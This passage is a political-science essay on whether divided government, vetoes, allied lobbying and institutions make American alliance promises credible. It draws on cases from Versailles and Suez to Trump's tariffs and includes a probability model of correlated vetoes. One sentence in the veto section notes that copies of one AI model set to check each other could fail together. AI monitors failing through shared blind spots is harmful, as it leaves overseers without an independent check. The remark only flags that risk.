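If the theory is right, democracies should be better at keeping promises to allies, because they usually have more people who can object to a breach. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this by looking at what happened to bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 when a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the old leader had. Such a change was associated with ending alliances before their scheduled date in non-democracies, but had no effect on the probability of ending them early in democracies.

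This evidence bears more directly than most on whether a promise will outlive the government that made it, which is what allies want to know. Leeds had earlier studied commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to violate their alliances, as were states whose power or way of making policy had changed. For an ally of the United States, the finding on democracies is more reassuring than the one on major powers.

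Democratic leaders may also plan for their own replacement. Mattes argues in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (2012) that they can bind later governments through the kind of alliance commitment they choose. If so, some of a democracy's reliability comes from how its leaders write treaties, and a democracy that preferred loose promises would be less reliable.

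Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured whether states intervened to help an ally, rather than how long alliances lasted, and found democracies less reliable. They argue that governments change often and that organised interests have an advantage over ordinary voters, for whom following foreign policy takes time and effort. A democracy's informal promises are therefore weak, which gives it more reason to sign formal treaties. Those treaties may last a long time even if the democracy is no more willing than other states to fight for them.

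The difference between keeping a treaty and acting on it may explain part of this conflict. A state can keep a treaty by doing nothing, and vetoes make doing nothing more likely. Intervention takes money and troops, so a veto can hinder it. Both results could then be correct, but this does not explain why Leeds found democracies more faithful in her earlier work, which also dealt with wartime commitments.

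Nieman and Gibler, describing research they published in *The Journal of Politics*, think democracies seem to be more reliable allies because of geography. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where allies rarely call on them for help, so they have few occasions to break a promise. Once Nieman and Gibler accounted for how dangerous a state's surroundings were, democracies were no more reliable than other states. Their example of a democracy failing under pressure is France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

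Even the overall rate at which states honour alliances in war is disputed. An influential estimate from 2000 put it at around 75 percent. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent. Because the overall rate is so sensitive to the period chosen, it would be unwise to rely heavily on a difference between types of government.

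None of these studies isolates divided government. A comparison of democracies with dictatorships groups Britain, where a prime minister with a solid majority faces few vetoes, with the United States, where a president faces several. The studies also deal mainly with partners that leave an alliance or fail to come to an ally's aid, so they provide little evidence about whether a protector will bully its allies.

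### Promises that need a vote

Vetoes make existing policy harder to change. They therefore make a promise harder to break if the United States has already made it and can keep it by leaving policy unchanged. They also make it harder to approve a pending promise.

In 1919 France gave up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for American and British guarantees to defend France. The Senate had to approve the American guarantee but never voted on it. The British guarantee depended on the American one, so France lost both. The Senate was also considering the Treaty of Versailles, which included membership of the League of Nations. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who led the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted reservations, one of which denied any obligation to defend other countries' territory unless Congress agreed in each case. Woodrow Wilson told Democrats to reject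 the treaty in that form. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, leaving it seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

Most of the senators voting therefore wanted some version of the promise, and so did the president, yet the United States made none. The rule that would have made the treaty hard to reverse also made it hard to approve. In 1949 the Truman administration avoided Wilson's mistake by consulting senators early, and they insisted on a treaty that left each country to decide what help to send. This weakened the promise to allies but allowed it to pass the Senate.

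Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) defends that trade. Martin argues that promises are more credible when legislatures regularly take part in making them, because the executive then learns early what lawmakers will refuse to fund or carry out. A government that bypasses its legislature can sign more agreements but will have more trouble implementing them. In the European Union, one of her cases, countries with strong parliamentary oversight of European policy, such as Denmark, had better records of putting common rules into national law. Her argument helps explain both 1919 and 1949, though it is little help to an ally that needs a promise quickly.

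After the Senate approves a treaty, Congress and the president can still disagree about any further decisions needed to keep the promise. When Harry Truman decided to send four more divisions to Europe, Senator Robert Taft and others denied that he could do so without Congress. They argued over this for the first three months of 1951. In April the Senate voted 69 to 21 for a resolution that endorsed the four divisions and declared that no more should go without congressional approval. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed Europeans that the 1949 treaty had not settled how many Americans would defend them.

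Stasavage noticed the same problem in public debt. If tax revenue collapses, a government that does nothing will default, so a single body can cause a default by refusing both new taxes and spending cuts. Delegation can change what happens when nobody agrees. Because payments to the English government increasingly went through the Bank of England, the bank could halt them after a default, so a deadlock would have hurt the government as well as its lenders. Stationing troops abroad had a similar effect on American promises, since a deadlock that would have kept the divisions at home before they sailed kept them in Germany once they were there.

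In May 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, proposed an amendment to halve the roughly 300,000 American troops in Europe by the end of the year. The Nixon administration fought it with the help of former officials from both parties, and the Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 36. This case supports the theory well because an attempt to weaken the promise met a veto player that wanted to keep it. Mansfield had attached his amendment to a bill extending military conscription, which Nixon badly wanted, so a presidential veto would also have blocked the extension. Here Congress threatened the commitment and the president defended it, so restraining a reckless executive is only part of Congress's historical role.

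### What a president can do alone

Three months later Nixon broke a different promise without needing anyone's vote. Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States exchanged foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but it no longer had enough gold to do this for every government that might ask. Nixon met with a small group of advisers at Camp David over a weekend, without consulting the allies, and on 15 August 1971 he announced on television that he was suspending the exchange and putting a 10 percent surcharge on imports.

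The dollar decision is the closest American parallel to the debts of the Stuart kings, and it fits poorly with the view that divided government protected allies. Foreign governments held a claim on the United States that the president could cancel alone. Requiring a vote in Congress might not have protected them either, since a congressional subcommittee had said earlier that month that the dollar was overvalued, and foreigners bore most of the cost of leaving gold. Allies kept some bargaining power because Nixon wanted them to revalue their currencies, and he dropped the surcharge in December after they agreed.

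The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. The constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not say who may end one. Jimmy Carter announced in December 1978 that he would terminate the defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power, and the treaty lapsed on schedule. Four justices considered this a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

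Congress took up something like Powell's invitation in December 2023. That year's defence act forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the Senate agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. A president who left anyway would be defying a statute, so a lawsuit should have a better chance than Goldwater's did, though the outcome would still be uncertain. The Justice Department advised in 2020 that Congress could not make a president wait before leaving the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, and a court might find that nobody had the right to sue.

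The bigger gap in the 2023 statute is that a president can ruin an alliance without leaving it. He could withdraw troops, or say that he would not fight for a particular member, and the treaty would remain in force. A later defence act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2025, partly closes this gap. It bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it certifies to Congress that the cut is in the national interest and that it has consulted the allies. Congress was now protecting the kind of deployment that Mansfield had wanted to cut. But the executive branch itself issues the certification, so the act can delay a determined president and make him give reasons, and may do little more.

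Trump's tariffs tested the courts and Congress more directly. In 2025 he used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to tax imports from almost every country, including close allies. Lower courts ruled against him that year, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs, with two Trump appointees in the majority. Trump responded with new tariffs under another law, which caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

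So the court was a real veto player, but it acted late. By the time it ruled, the European Union had accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports, and Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Firms that had paid the unlawful tariffs could ask for refunds, but governments that had made concessions to avoid them had no such claim, and might hesitate to reopen their deals with a president who could still hurt them in other ways.

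Congress had less effect. In October 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergency declarations behind several of the tariffs, with a few Republicans joining the Democrats, but Republican leaders in the House had already changed its rules to avoid a vote. Even if both chambers had acted, Trump could have vetoed the result, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each chamber. Once Congress has let a president act first, his action becomes the existing policy, and the checks meant to restrain him make that policy harder to reverse.

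Control of money is supposed to be Congress's strongest check, as it was Parliament's after 1688. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had voted to spend. The order was provisional, but the money was due to expire within days. The tariff ruling counts against the conclusion some scholars draw from this period, that the presidency is now essentially unconstrained abroad. The narrower complaint that the remaining checks are slow and leave out much of what allies care about is harder to answer.

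Checks on a president also need someone who can enforce them. English lenders could trust Parliament's vetoes partly because Parliament's side had removed two kings. The House of Representatives has impeached several presidents, but the Senate has never convicted one.

### When the vetoes move together

Vetoes protect a promise more when the bodies holding them don't think alike. Suppose that breaking a promise requires the agreement of the president, the House and the Senate, and that each has a 50 percent chance of favouring it. The chance that all three favour breaking it is 12.5 percent if they decide independently, but 50 percent if they always think alike.

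Now suppose that with probability 0.6 they act as one, because the same party controls all of them and follows its leader, and that otherwise they decide independently. When they act as one, there is a 50 percent chance that they break the promise. The total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35,

or 35 percent, nearly three times as high. The table extends this to other numbers of bodies. All the probabilities are illustrative.

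| Bodies that must agree | Chance of a breach if independent | Chance of a breach if they act as one 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

When the bodies are independent, each new veto halves the danger. In the last column the danger never falls below 30 percent, however many vetoes there are, because extra bodies don't help when all of them act as one. Engineers call it correlated failure when checks fail together because they share a cause. Copies of one AI model set to check each other could be vulnerable to it too.

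The difference is large enough to change an ally's decision. In the starting case, an ally joins only if it thinks restraint is at least two-thirds likely. Three independent vetoes put the likelihood at 87.5 percent, so the ally joins. If the same three vetoes are correlated, the likelihood is 65 percent and the ally narrowly decides to hedge, even though the constitution is the same.

Rachel Myrick's *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) gives reasons to think that American vetoes have become more correlated. Myrick credits democracies with three advantages in foreign affairs: their policies are stable, their signals are credible and they keep their agreements. All three depend on voters and rival politicians being willing to punish a leader. In an extremely polarised country, a leader's own party will support him almost whatever he does. The opposition attacks him just as predictably,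 so few of his supporters listen to it. If the president's party controls the House and Senate, they are therefore unlikely to stop him, even though they are formally separate from him.

When different parties control the different branches, polarisation can also prevent promises from being made, because an opposition that gains by denying the president any success may block one that it would once have supported. This affects treaties most, since neither party normally holds two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents can instead make agreements on their own authority, but their successors can cancel those just as easily. American promises may therefore be harder for an ally to obtain, as well as harder to break, under divided control than under unified control.

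Agreement between the branches can also help an ally. If keeping a promise requires all three bodies to approve new money or troops, and each favours doing so with probability 0.5, independent bodies will keep it only 12.5 percent of the time and the correlated ones 35 percent. The lenders who prospered under a united Whig government benefited from such agreement, but they were secure only while the party in power was on their side. An ally that depends on one American party likewise has to worry about every election.

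Separate branches of government can agree for reasons other than shared party. In October 2002 the Senate had a Democratic majority, but it voted 77 to 23 to authorise Republican president George W. Bush to invade Iraq, despite objections from France and Germany. The attacks of September 2001 had frightened both parties, and many Democrats did not want to look weak before an election.

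## How much influence did allies have inside American policymaking?

France and Germany had no vote in the American decision to invade Iraq, but they had embassies in Washington, seats on NATO's council and decades of contacts with American officials. An ally that dislikes an American plan can complain to the State Department. If that fails, it can try the Pentagon, a sympathetic senator or an American company that does business in both countries. Ikenberry notes that Europeans and Japanese elect nobody in Washington but do have representatives there. Such channels, called "voice opportunities", are supposed to reassure allies while a policy is still taking shape.

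Seeing a decision coming helps an ally much less than being able to influence it, and influence helps less than the power to stop it. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy sent Dean Acheson to Paris to tell Charles de Gaulle that the United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba and would blockade the island. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him. Acheson admitted that it was to inform him, and de Gaulle supported the blockade anyway.

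The arithmetic of trust gives a rough idea of how much influence an ally needs. In the starting case, its trust threshold is two-thirds. Suppose it expects the leader to plan some exploitation half the time, and can talk the leader out of a share s of those plans. The likelihood of restraint is then

0.5 + 0.5 × s,

which reaches two-thirds when s is one-third. An ally with a veto would have an s of 1, and one that could only watch would have an s of 0. In this example, then, an ally doesn't need a veto, but it does need to win about one argument in three.

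### British advice about other people's wars

Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), the main study of how often allies got their way, argues that the West European and Canadian allies had more influence on American policy during the Cold War than most analysts assume. He attributes this influence to a shared expectation that allies would consult each other in good time, and to the allies' use of domestic political pressure as a bargaining argument. He also stresses transgovernmental coalitions, in which officials of different governments work together, often against colleagues in their own capitals, and transnational coalitions, which involve companies or other private groups.

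In the Korean War, the allies wanted to keep the fighting from spreading to China. In November 1950 Washington asked several of them about letting American pilots chase enemy aircraft across the Chinese border. They objected, and Washington dropped the idea. Later that month Harry Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was always under consideration, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman told him privately that he would consult Britain before using the bomb. Truman's advisers then persuaded him not to put this in writing, and the public statement promised only to keep Attlee informed.

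Risse-Kappen concludes that consultation with allies helped to confine the war to Korea, keep nuclear weapons out of it and bring about the armistice. But American generals had their own reasons to avoid war with China, which would have tied down forces they wanted for Europe. The allies also lost an important argument in November 1950, when Britain proposed a demilitarised zone south of the Chinese border but American troops kept advancing until China attacked in strength.

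Britain had more influence in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, wanted a treaty, and so did some State Department officials and several of the president's science advisers. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were much less keen. In March 1960 Macmillan flew to see Dwight Eisenhower and helped persuade him to accept a temporary halt to small underground tests, which were hard to detect. The moratorium lasted nearly three years under two presidents. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing troubled the talks throughout, and the moratorium collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

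In early 1963 Macmillan pressed Kennedy to try again for a test ban, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Britain had hoped to ban those too. This is still good evidence for the access argument, because Britain lobbied two presidents for five years and American policy moved most of the way towards the British position.

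In a master's thesis, *Cooperation within NATO*, Bures (1997) examined Korea, Suez and the test ban to see what gave Britain and France their influence. Bures found that unity between the allies mattered, but having partners inside the American government mattered more. This suggests that allies mostly strengthen one side of an argument Americans are already having, so they have no side to support when Americans agree with one another.

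In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers discussed consulting the allies on the first day and decided against it, although Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, favoured it. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, said afterwards that the United States could never have acted if it had needed to satisfy the British and French governments. But in the second week, Macmillan and Kennedy spoke by telephone almost daily. Macmillan wanted a negotiated settlement and advised strongly against invading Cuba. Kennedy did negotiate, but he was already inclined to, and Risse-Kappen accepts that it is unclear whether the British advice made a crucial difference.

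He puts more weight on Kennedy's constant worry about West Berlin, which the Soviet Union could easily have seized in retaliation. This worry helped turn Kennedy from an air strike towards a blockade. But it is weak evidence that access gave allies influence. Kennedy cared about Berlin whether or not anyone from the city could reach him, and a closed government that valued Berlin would have had the same fear.

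In all three cases, allies were mainly trying to change how the United States treated its enemies. This mattered to them, since a nuclear war might have destroyed Europe. But the commitment problem is about how a strong state treats its partners, and access helped allies less when the dispute was about them.

### When the quarrel was with an ally

One such dispute during the missile crisis concerned the Jupiter nuclear missiles that the United States had put in Turkey under a 1957 NATO decision. The Turkish government saw them as proof of the American commitment to defend Turkey. Moscow wanted them removed in exchange for removing its own missiles from Cuba. Turkish diplomats told the American and British ambassadors that they were not completely opposed, as long as some time passed and NATO discussed it first.

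On 27 October Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters, but only if Moscow kept the deal secret. The president's advisers had agreed that removing them required Turkey's approval, but the United States made the promise before Turkey had a chance to refuse, and then had to obtain that approval. Turkey's views still affected the deal, since they were a reason for the secrecy and for offering Turkey some military compensation.

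The Suez crisis of 1956 went much worse for the allies involved. After Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France wanted to retake it by force and overthrow him, while the United States wanted a negotiated settlement. The three governments exchanged views through the usual channels for about three months. Britain and France therefore had plenty of access and knew that the United States opposed an invasion, but they did not change its policy.

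Access even helped mislead the British. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, sometimes seemed to favour stronger action against Nasser and then backed away from it. Ten days before the invasion of Egypt, he assured the British that relations between the two countries rested on a firm foundation. British ministers convinced themselves that the United States would side with them over Egypt if it had to choose. They hid their plans from Washington and joined France and Israel in the attack. The United States then withheld the financial help Britain needed to support the pound, and Eisenhower said the attackers should be left "to boil in their own oil". Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and soon withdrew.

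Risse-Kappen argues that Washington resorted to this coercion because its closest allies had deceived it and it no longer felt bound by the usual courtesies. The disagreement over Egypt was not enough to explain it, in his view, because Washington could have simply condemned the invasion at the United Nations. Both sides then worked to repair the damage. NATO strengthened its consultation procedures in December 1956, and in 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, which London had wanted for years.

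Washington also had ordinary strategic reasons to be harsh, including the fear that Arab states would turn to Moscow, and one case can't show how much these mattered compared with anger at the deception. Even if his explanation is right, it offers allies little comfort, because the norm against coercion held only while the United States itself judged that they were behaving properly.

He later made a related objection to the idea of a benign hegemon in Ikenberry's collection *America Unrivaled*, where he writes as Thomas Risse. He thinks weaker states can rely on a hegemon's restraint only if shared norms have some force of their own. Suez suggests that they do, because both governments plainly felt that something had gone wrong and needed mending, but it also shows that these norms can break down within days.

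### Japan says no

Japanese companies were probably the most successful foreign users of American openness. Katzenstein and Tsujinaka (1995), in *“Bullying,” “Buying,” and “Binding”*, give the example of Toshiba. In 1987 Americans learned that one of its subsidiaries had sold sensitive technology to the Soviet Union, and many in Congress wanted a boycott of the whole group. Toshiba ran a sophisticated public relations campaign that undercut support for the boycott. The 1988 trade law banned imports from the subsidiary for three years and barred the parent company from federal contracts, a much less severe punishment than Toshiba's critics had wanted.

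Japanese firms could lobby Congress, while American firms had to rely on their own government to put pressure on Tokyo. American carmakers used their connections in Congress and the White House to start the talks that led Japan to limit its car exports in 1981. When business was bad again a decade later, their chief executives went to Tokyo with President George H. W. Bush to demand more sales.

Ikenberry reads the trade disputes of the 1990s as evidence that this access weakened American leverage. In July 1993 the Clinton administration began talks to get Japan to accept numerical targets for imports. Japan's economy was in a slump and the Cold War was over, so American power over Japan seemed to be growing. Yet in February 1994 the prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, let a summit with Bill Clinton fail rather than agree to targets. In May 1995 Clinton threatened punitive tariffs on $6 billion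 of Japanese luxury cars. He settled for voluntary plans by Japanese carmakers and American sales forecasts that did not bind the Japanese government.

But Japan had just as much access in the 1980s, when it usually gave way to American trade demands. In *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining*, Schoppa (1999) examines complaints under Section 301, the law that lets the United States threaten sanctions over foreign trade barriers. He finds that until 1992 Japan was on average more responsive to these threats than any other major American trading partner. Concessions on beef, tobacco and semiconductors alone produced about $3 billion in extra American exports to Japan. In 1986 Japan even agreed to help foreign firms reach 20 percent of its semiconductor market, the kind of target it refused in 1994.

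Access didn't suddenly widen in 1993, so it can't explain why Japan's behaviour changed so abruptly. Schoppa makes the same point about economic power. In the early 1970s Japan depended on exports to the United States at least six times as heavily as the United States depended on exports to Japan, and by the early 1990s the ratio was about 3.3. That gradual shift made refusal easier but doesn't explain its timing. He attributes the change to the end of the Cold War, after which Japanese officials stopped seeing their country as a junior partner, and to the rise of a younger generation whose careers began after the American occupation. Japanese officials had also lost trust in American negotiators, who had treated the semiconductor goal and a later forecast of car-part purchases as firm promises.

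New trade rules also gave Japan a better way to resist American pressure. Under the old system, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling. The December 1993 agreement that created the World Trade Organization removed this power, so Japan could now expect an international panel to declare unilateral American sanctions illegal. In 1996 Japan refused to negotiate under threat over photographic film, so the United States took the case to the WTO and lost on all major points the following year.

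The WTO, which Ikenberry mentions as an additional help to Japan, deserves at least as much credit as access does. Openness in Washington let Japan argue with American officials, and the WTO gave it somewhere to take a dispute if they would not listen. But the WTO can't be the whole explanation either, because it did not open until January 1995, almost a year after Hosokawa's refusal. Limits on American access to Japan's own government also gave it some protection. When the Clinton administration wanted to press for a tax cut in 1993, Japan's finance ministry vetoed a visit by a senior Treasury official.

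Washington later weakened this outside check by blocking new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019. Japan still had its lobbyists in Washington in 2025, when it gave way over Trump's tariffs. Much else had changed by then, but the contrast with 1995 suggests that lobbying protects an ally much less than the ability to refuse American demands.

### Who can pay for a hearing

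Foreign lobbying may still succeed in smaller disputes. American producers have good reason to ask for protection from imports, and consumers, who each lose only a little, rarely organise against it. Foreign exporters have the motive and the money to oppose it. Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006), in *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy*, tested this with new data on foreign political activity in the United States. They found that tariffs and other import barriers were lower where foreign lobbying was heavier, and pointed out that this could benefit Americans by lowering prices. One reason for caution is that exporters may lobby where they already expect to succeed.

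Foreigners can also find support among American firms. Kalyanpur, in the blog *The Price of Power*, describes research by Kim and Milner (2019) which found that companies increase their lobbying spending by roughly half within two years of becoming multinational. They also become more likely to lobby on tariffs, but no more likely to lobby on taxes. A firm with factories abroad has its own reasons to oppose a trade war, so an ally that hosts those factories may not need to hire lobbyists.

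An ally with few exports and little American investment gets much less from this system, and other people's access to policymakers may harm it. In the early 1950s, Guatemala's elected government took land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. The company hired well-connected lobbyists and publicists to persuade Washington that Guatemala was falling to communism. Guatemala had an embassy there, but fewer supporters than the company. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the government, though the company's campaign may not have been decisive, because the Eisenhower administration had its own fears about communism.

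Access can also distort what American officials tell the public. Pevehouse and Vabulas, in *Nudging the Needle* (2019), found that governments that lobbied more in the United States got more favourable State Department reports on their human rights records. Sometimes influence is corrupt. In July 2024 a jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez, a former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes and conspiring to act as an agent of Egypt. Prosecutors said he had secretly written a letter for Egypt asking other senators to release $300 million in aid.

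Adversaries can use the same openness. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to an American company that published political videos. The charges relied partly on the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments or organisations to register and disclose that work. The law doesn't forbid the work and it exempts diplomats, so in principle allies can keep their access while the public can see paid influence.

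The government has since reduced its use of that law. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement and guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. An ally's lobbyists now have less reason to fear prosecution over their paperwork, but so do its rivals' lobbyists, and the ally may find it harder to learn who else is trying to influence Washington.

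### Whose weakness?

Deudney and Ikenberry's source on Japan's influence in Washington is Pat Choate's *Agents of Influence: How Japan Manipulates America's Political and Economic System* (1990), an attack on that influence. They accept Choate's facts but disagree with his judgement, arguing that Japan's access, though a weakness for the American state, is a strength for the American system as a whole. Japan depends heavily on the United States for its defence, and being able to influence American decisions makes that dependence easier to accept. They don't think it matters much that Americans lack similar access in Tokyo, because Japan is the weaker partner and needs more reassurance.

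This is a good answer to the complaint that foreign influence always harms the host, and the evidence on tariffs supports it. It works less well for adversaries, whose influence doesn't help hold an alliance together. Americans who lose from foreign lobbying would also have to tolerate it for the sake of an order whose benefits they may not notice. A car worker who blames Japanese lobbyists for a factory closure has little reason to see their access as a strength, and can vote for politicians who promise to end it.

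Deudney and Ikenberry also argue that constant contact changes what governments want, so fewer conflicts arise. This is plausible, but the weaker government may do most of the changing. If Japanese officials come to share Washington's views after years of working with Americans, the two governments will quarrel less, but Japanese voters might not regard this as American restraint.

Even a well-connected ally can lose its access when it most needs it, because American officials decide whom to include. In 2021 the United States, Britain and Australia spent months secretly negotiating a deal to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australia already had a contract worth tens of billions of dollars to buy submarines from France, which would have objected to the new deal. The three governments told France only hours before they announced it on 15 September. France recalled its ambassador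 to Washington, who had been there throughout the negotiations.

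## Was openness what reassured America's allies?

France sent its ambassador back to Washington about two weeks later and stayed in NATO. Allies have complained about the United States for decades, but very few have ended their alliance with it or armed against it. Deudney and Ikenberry credit American openness with much of this patience. But allies that badly needed protection might have been just as patient with a closed United States.

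States balance against a hegemon by arming themselves or forming alliances to counter it. If openness reassured America's allies, other states should do little balancing against an open hegemon and more against a closed one, and allies' trust should fall when a hegemon's domestic checks weaken.

The expectation that other powers would not balance against the United States held up well in the 1990s. The Soviet collapse left the country without an equal, and Ikenberry organized *America Unrivaled* around the question of why the other great powers had not combined against it. Between 1995 and 2000, Germany's military spending fell from about $35 billion to $33 billion at constant prices, and Japan's rose only from $37 billion to $38 billion. Kenneth Waltz answered that a balance would return one day, though he could not use his theory to predict when. Risse pointed out in the same volume that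 a forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong. Still, the lack of balancing supports the case for openness only if other explanations don't predict it, and several do.

### Threat, profit, power and distance

The simplest rival explanation is the Soviet threat. NATO's European members lived within reach of the Soviet army, while the United States was an ocean away. In *A Flawed Framework* (2019), Glaser argues that this threat explains the basics of the alliance very well. States ally against whoever threatens them most, and the greater that threat, the more risk they will accept from an ally. West Europeans let American troops onto their soil, and most chose not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both choices left them more exposed to the United States, but they thought the Soviet Union was the greater danger.

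Ikenberry replies that the United States built two orders after the war, one to contain the Soviet Union and one to prevent a return to the closed economic blocs of the 1930s. The founding documents of the second, the Atlantic Charter of 1941 and the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944, came before the Cold War. He also points out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Japan strengthened their alliance in 1996 and NATO took in three new members in 1999.

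The alliances' survival is weaker evidence than it looks, as the trust threshold shows. In the earlier example, an ally that thought restraint as likely as not joined because a Soviet threat cut its threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. Larger gains from American protection and markets would do the same if they raised the value of a restrained leader from 10 to 40, since

(0 + 20) / (40 + 20) = 1/3.

With both the Soviet threat and profit in place, the threshold is only 1/6. When the threat disappears, the threshold rises to 1/3, and the ally stays even though it trusts the United States no more than before. So NATO's survival shows that something besides the Soviet threat helped hold it together, but that could have been profit.

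Allies profited greatly from the American-led order. Ikenberry cites Robert Gilpin's view that the order rested on the dollar and American military protection. Japan and the smaller Asian exporters grew rich partly because the United States bought their goods and tolerated huge trade deficits. Most allies were willing to hold dollars because they feared that a collapse of the currency might send American troops home, which suggests dependence more than trust. Ikenberry accounts for this dependence by describing two bargains. In the "realist" bargain, allies get protection and markets in return for supporting American leadership. In the "liberal" bargain, they accept that leadership because the United States opens itself to them and follows common rules. The liberal bargain makes sense as a response to the risks of the realist one, since an ally that relies on American markets has more to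 lose if Washington exploits it. But an ally that cared only about protection and markets would also have stayed in the order.

William Wohlforth thinks the lack of balancing needs no special explanation, because American power was too great to balance. He compares it with Napoleon's. By 1811 France had been at war for most of two decades and had defeated five coalitions. Russia, the one continental power still able to resist, was helping France against Britain. Balancing is difficult because each state would rather leave resistance to others, worries more about its neighbours than about a distant, stronger power, and loses some freedom by tying itself to allies. Above a certain concentration of power, it becomes prohibitively difficult. France reached that point for a few years, and the United States was much further ahead of its rivals than France had been. It accounted for 55 percent of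 the military spending of the seven strongest powers while devoting only 3 to 4 percent of its economy to its military.

Wohlforth deliberately leaves democracy and institutions out of his argument. He reasons as if only the distribution of resources had changed since the eighteenth century, and still predicts that other states will not balance against the United States. If he is right, a closed United States would have met as little resistance as an open one.

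Europe is a problem for this argument. The European Union's economy was nearly as large as the American one, and Britain and France already had nuclear weapons. Risse concludes that Europeans had the means to balance the United States but lacked the will. Wohlforth himself had written that the world would be bipolar if the European Union were a state. Ikenberry accepts that the order would not have taken shape without American power, but he thinks American institutions and ideas made that power tolerable. Europe's behaviour suggests that something besides weakness kept it from balancing the United States, though the reason could have been habit, profit or shared values as easily as openness.

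Distance is a less contentious rival explanation, since Ikenberry himself lists it among the supports of the American order. Two oceans make American power less frightening, and also useful to countries that fear a neighbour. Mexico, which had no ocean between it and the United States, lost about half its territory in the war of 1846 to 1848, even though the United States had a Congress, a free press and an opposition party that denounced the war. Openness was therefore not enough to restrain the United States, but conquest was more acceptable then, so the war is weak evidence of how it would have treated a nearby France in 1950.

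### Can institutions hold a strong state back?

Ikenberry thinks openness and institutions work together, because treaties give allies regular occasions to use their access. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of *After Victory* but doubts that institutions such as NATO can limit a hegemon. As Glaser reports, Schweller's examples include Eisenhower's refusal to back Britain and France over Suez, and Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. Schweller also points out that the Kennedy administration overrode allied objections to adopt "flexible response", a strategy of meeting a Soviet attack in stages before resorting to all-out nuclear war.

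Glaser goes further, arguing that states value the future less than the present, so if the stakes are high enough, a powerful state's immediate gain from breaking an agreement will outweigh the damage to its reputation. A weak ally most needs protection in those cases. Institutions can therefore reassure it about tariffs and committee procedures, but much less about abandonment or attack.

Glaser admits that Schweller's examples show the United States ignoring its allies' wishes, whereas the allies' deeper fear was that it would turn on them. That description fits the opening to China and flexible response, but it fits Suez less well, because there the United States used financial pressure against Britain itself. Glaser prefers the example of West Germany, which Britain and France feared would recover and rearm after the war. Some American officials, including George Kennan, favoured tying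 it into a purely European institution. The British and French doubted that this would hold West Germany, and insisted on having the United States in Europe as well. If institutions could bind a strong state, Britain and France would have had less need of American troops.

Ikenberry had already conceded part of this in 2002, when he wrote that limits on power between states are never as clear or as certain as those inside a constitutional state. He relies instead on the American-led order becoming harder to leave over time. Once Microsoft had an early lead, other firms wrote programs for its system and users learned those programs, so switching became hard even for people who preferred something else. In the same way, he argues, governments, companies and armed forces have built so much around American-led institutions that a rival order would have to be far better to replace them.

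This explains well why the order has lasted, but it weakens the claim about reassurance. A company can keep using Microsoft's software for years without trusting Microsoft, because switching is hard. An ally can stay in the American order for the same reason, and leaving may be harder for the ally than for the United States.

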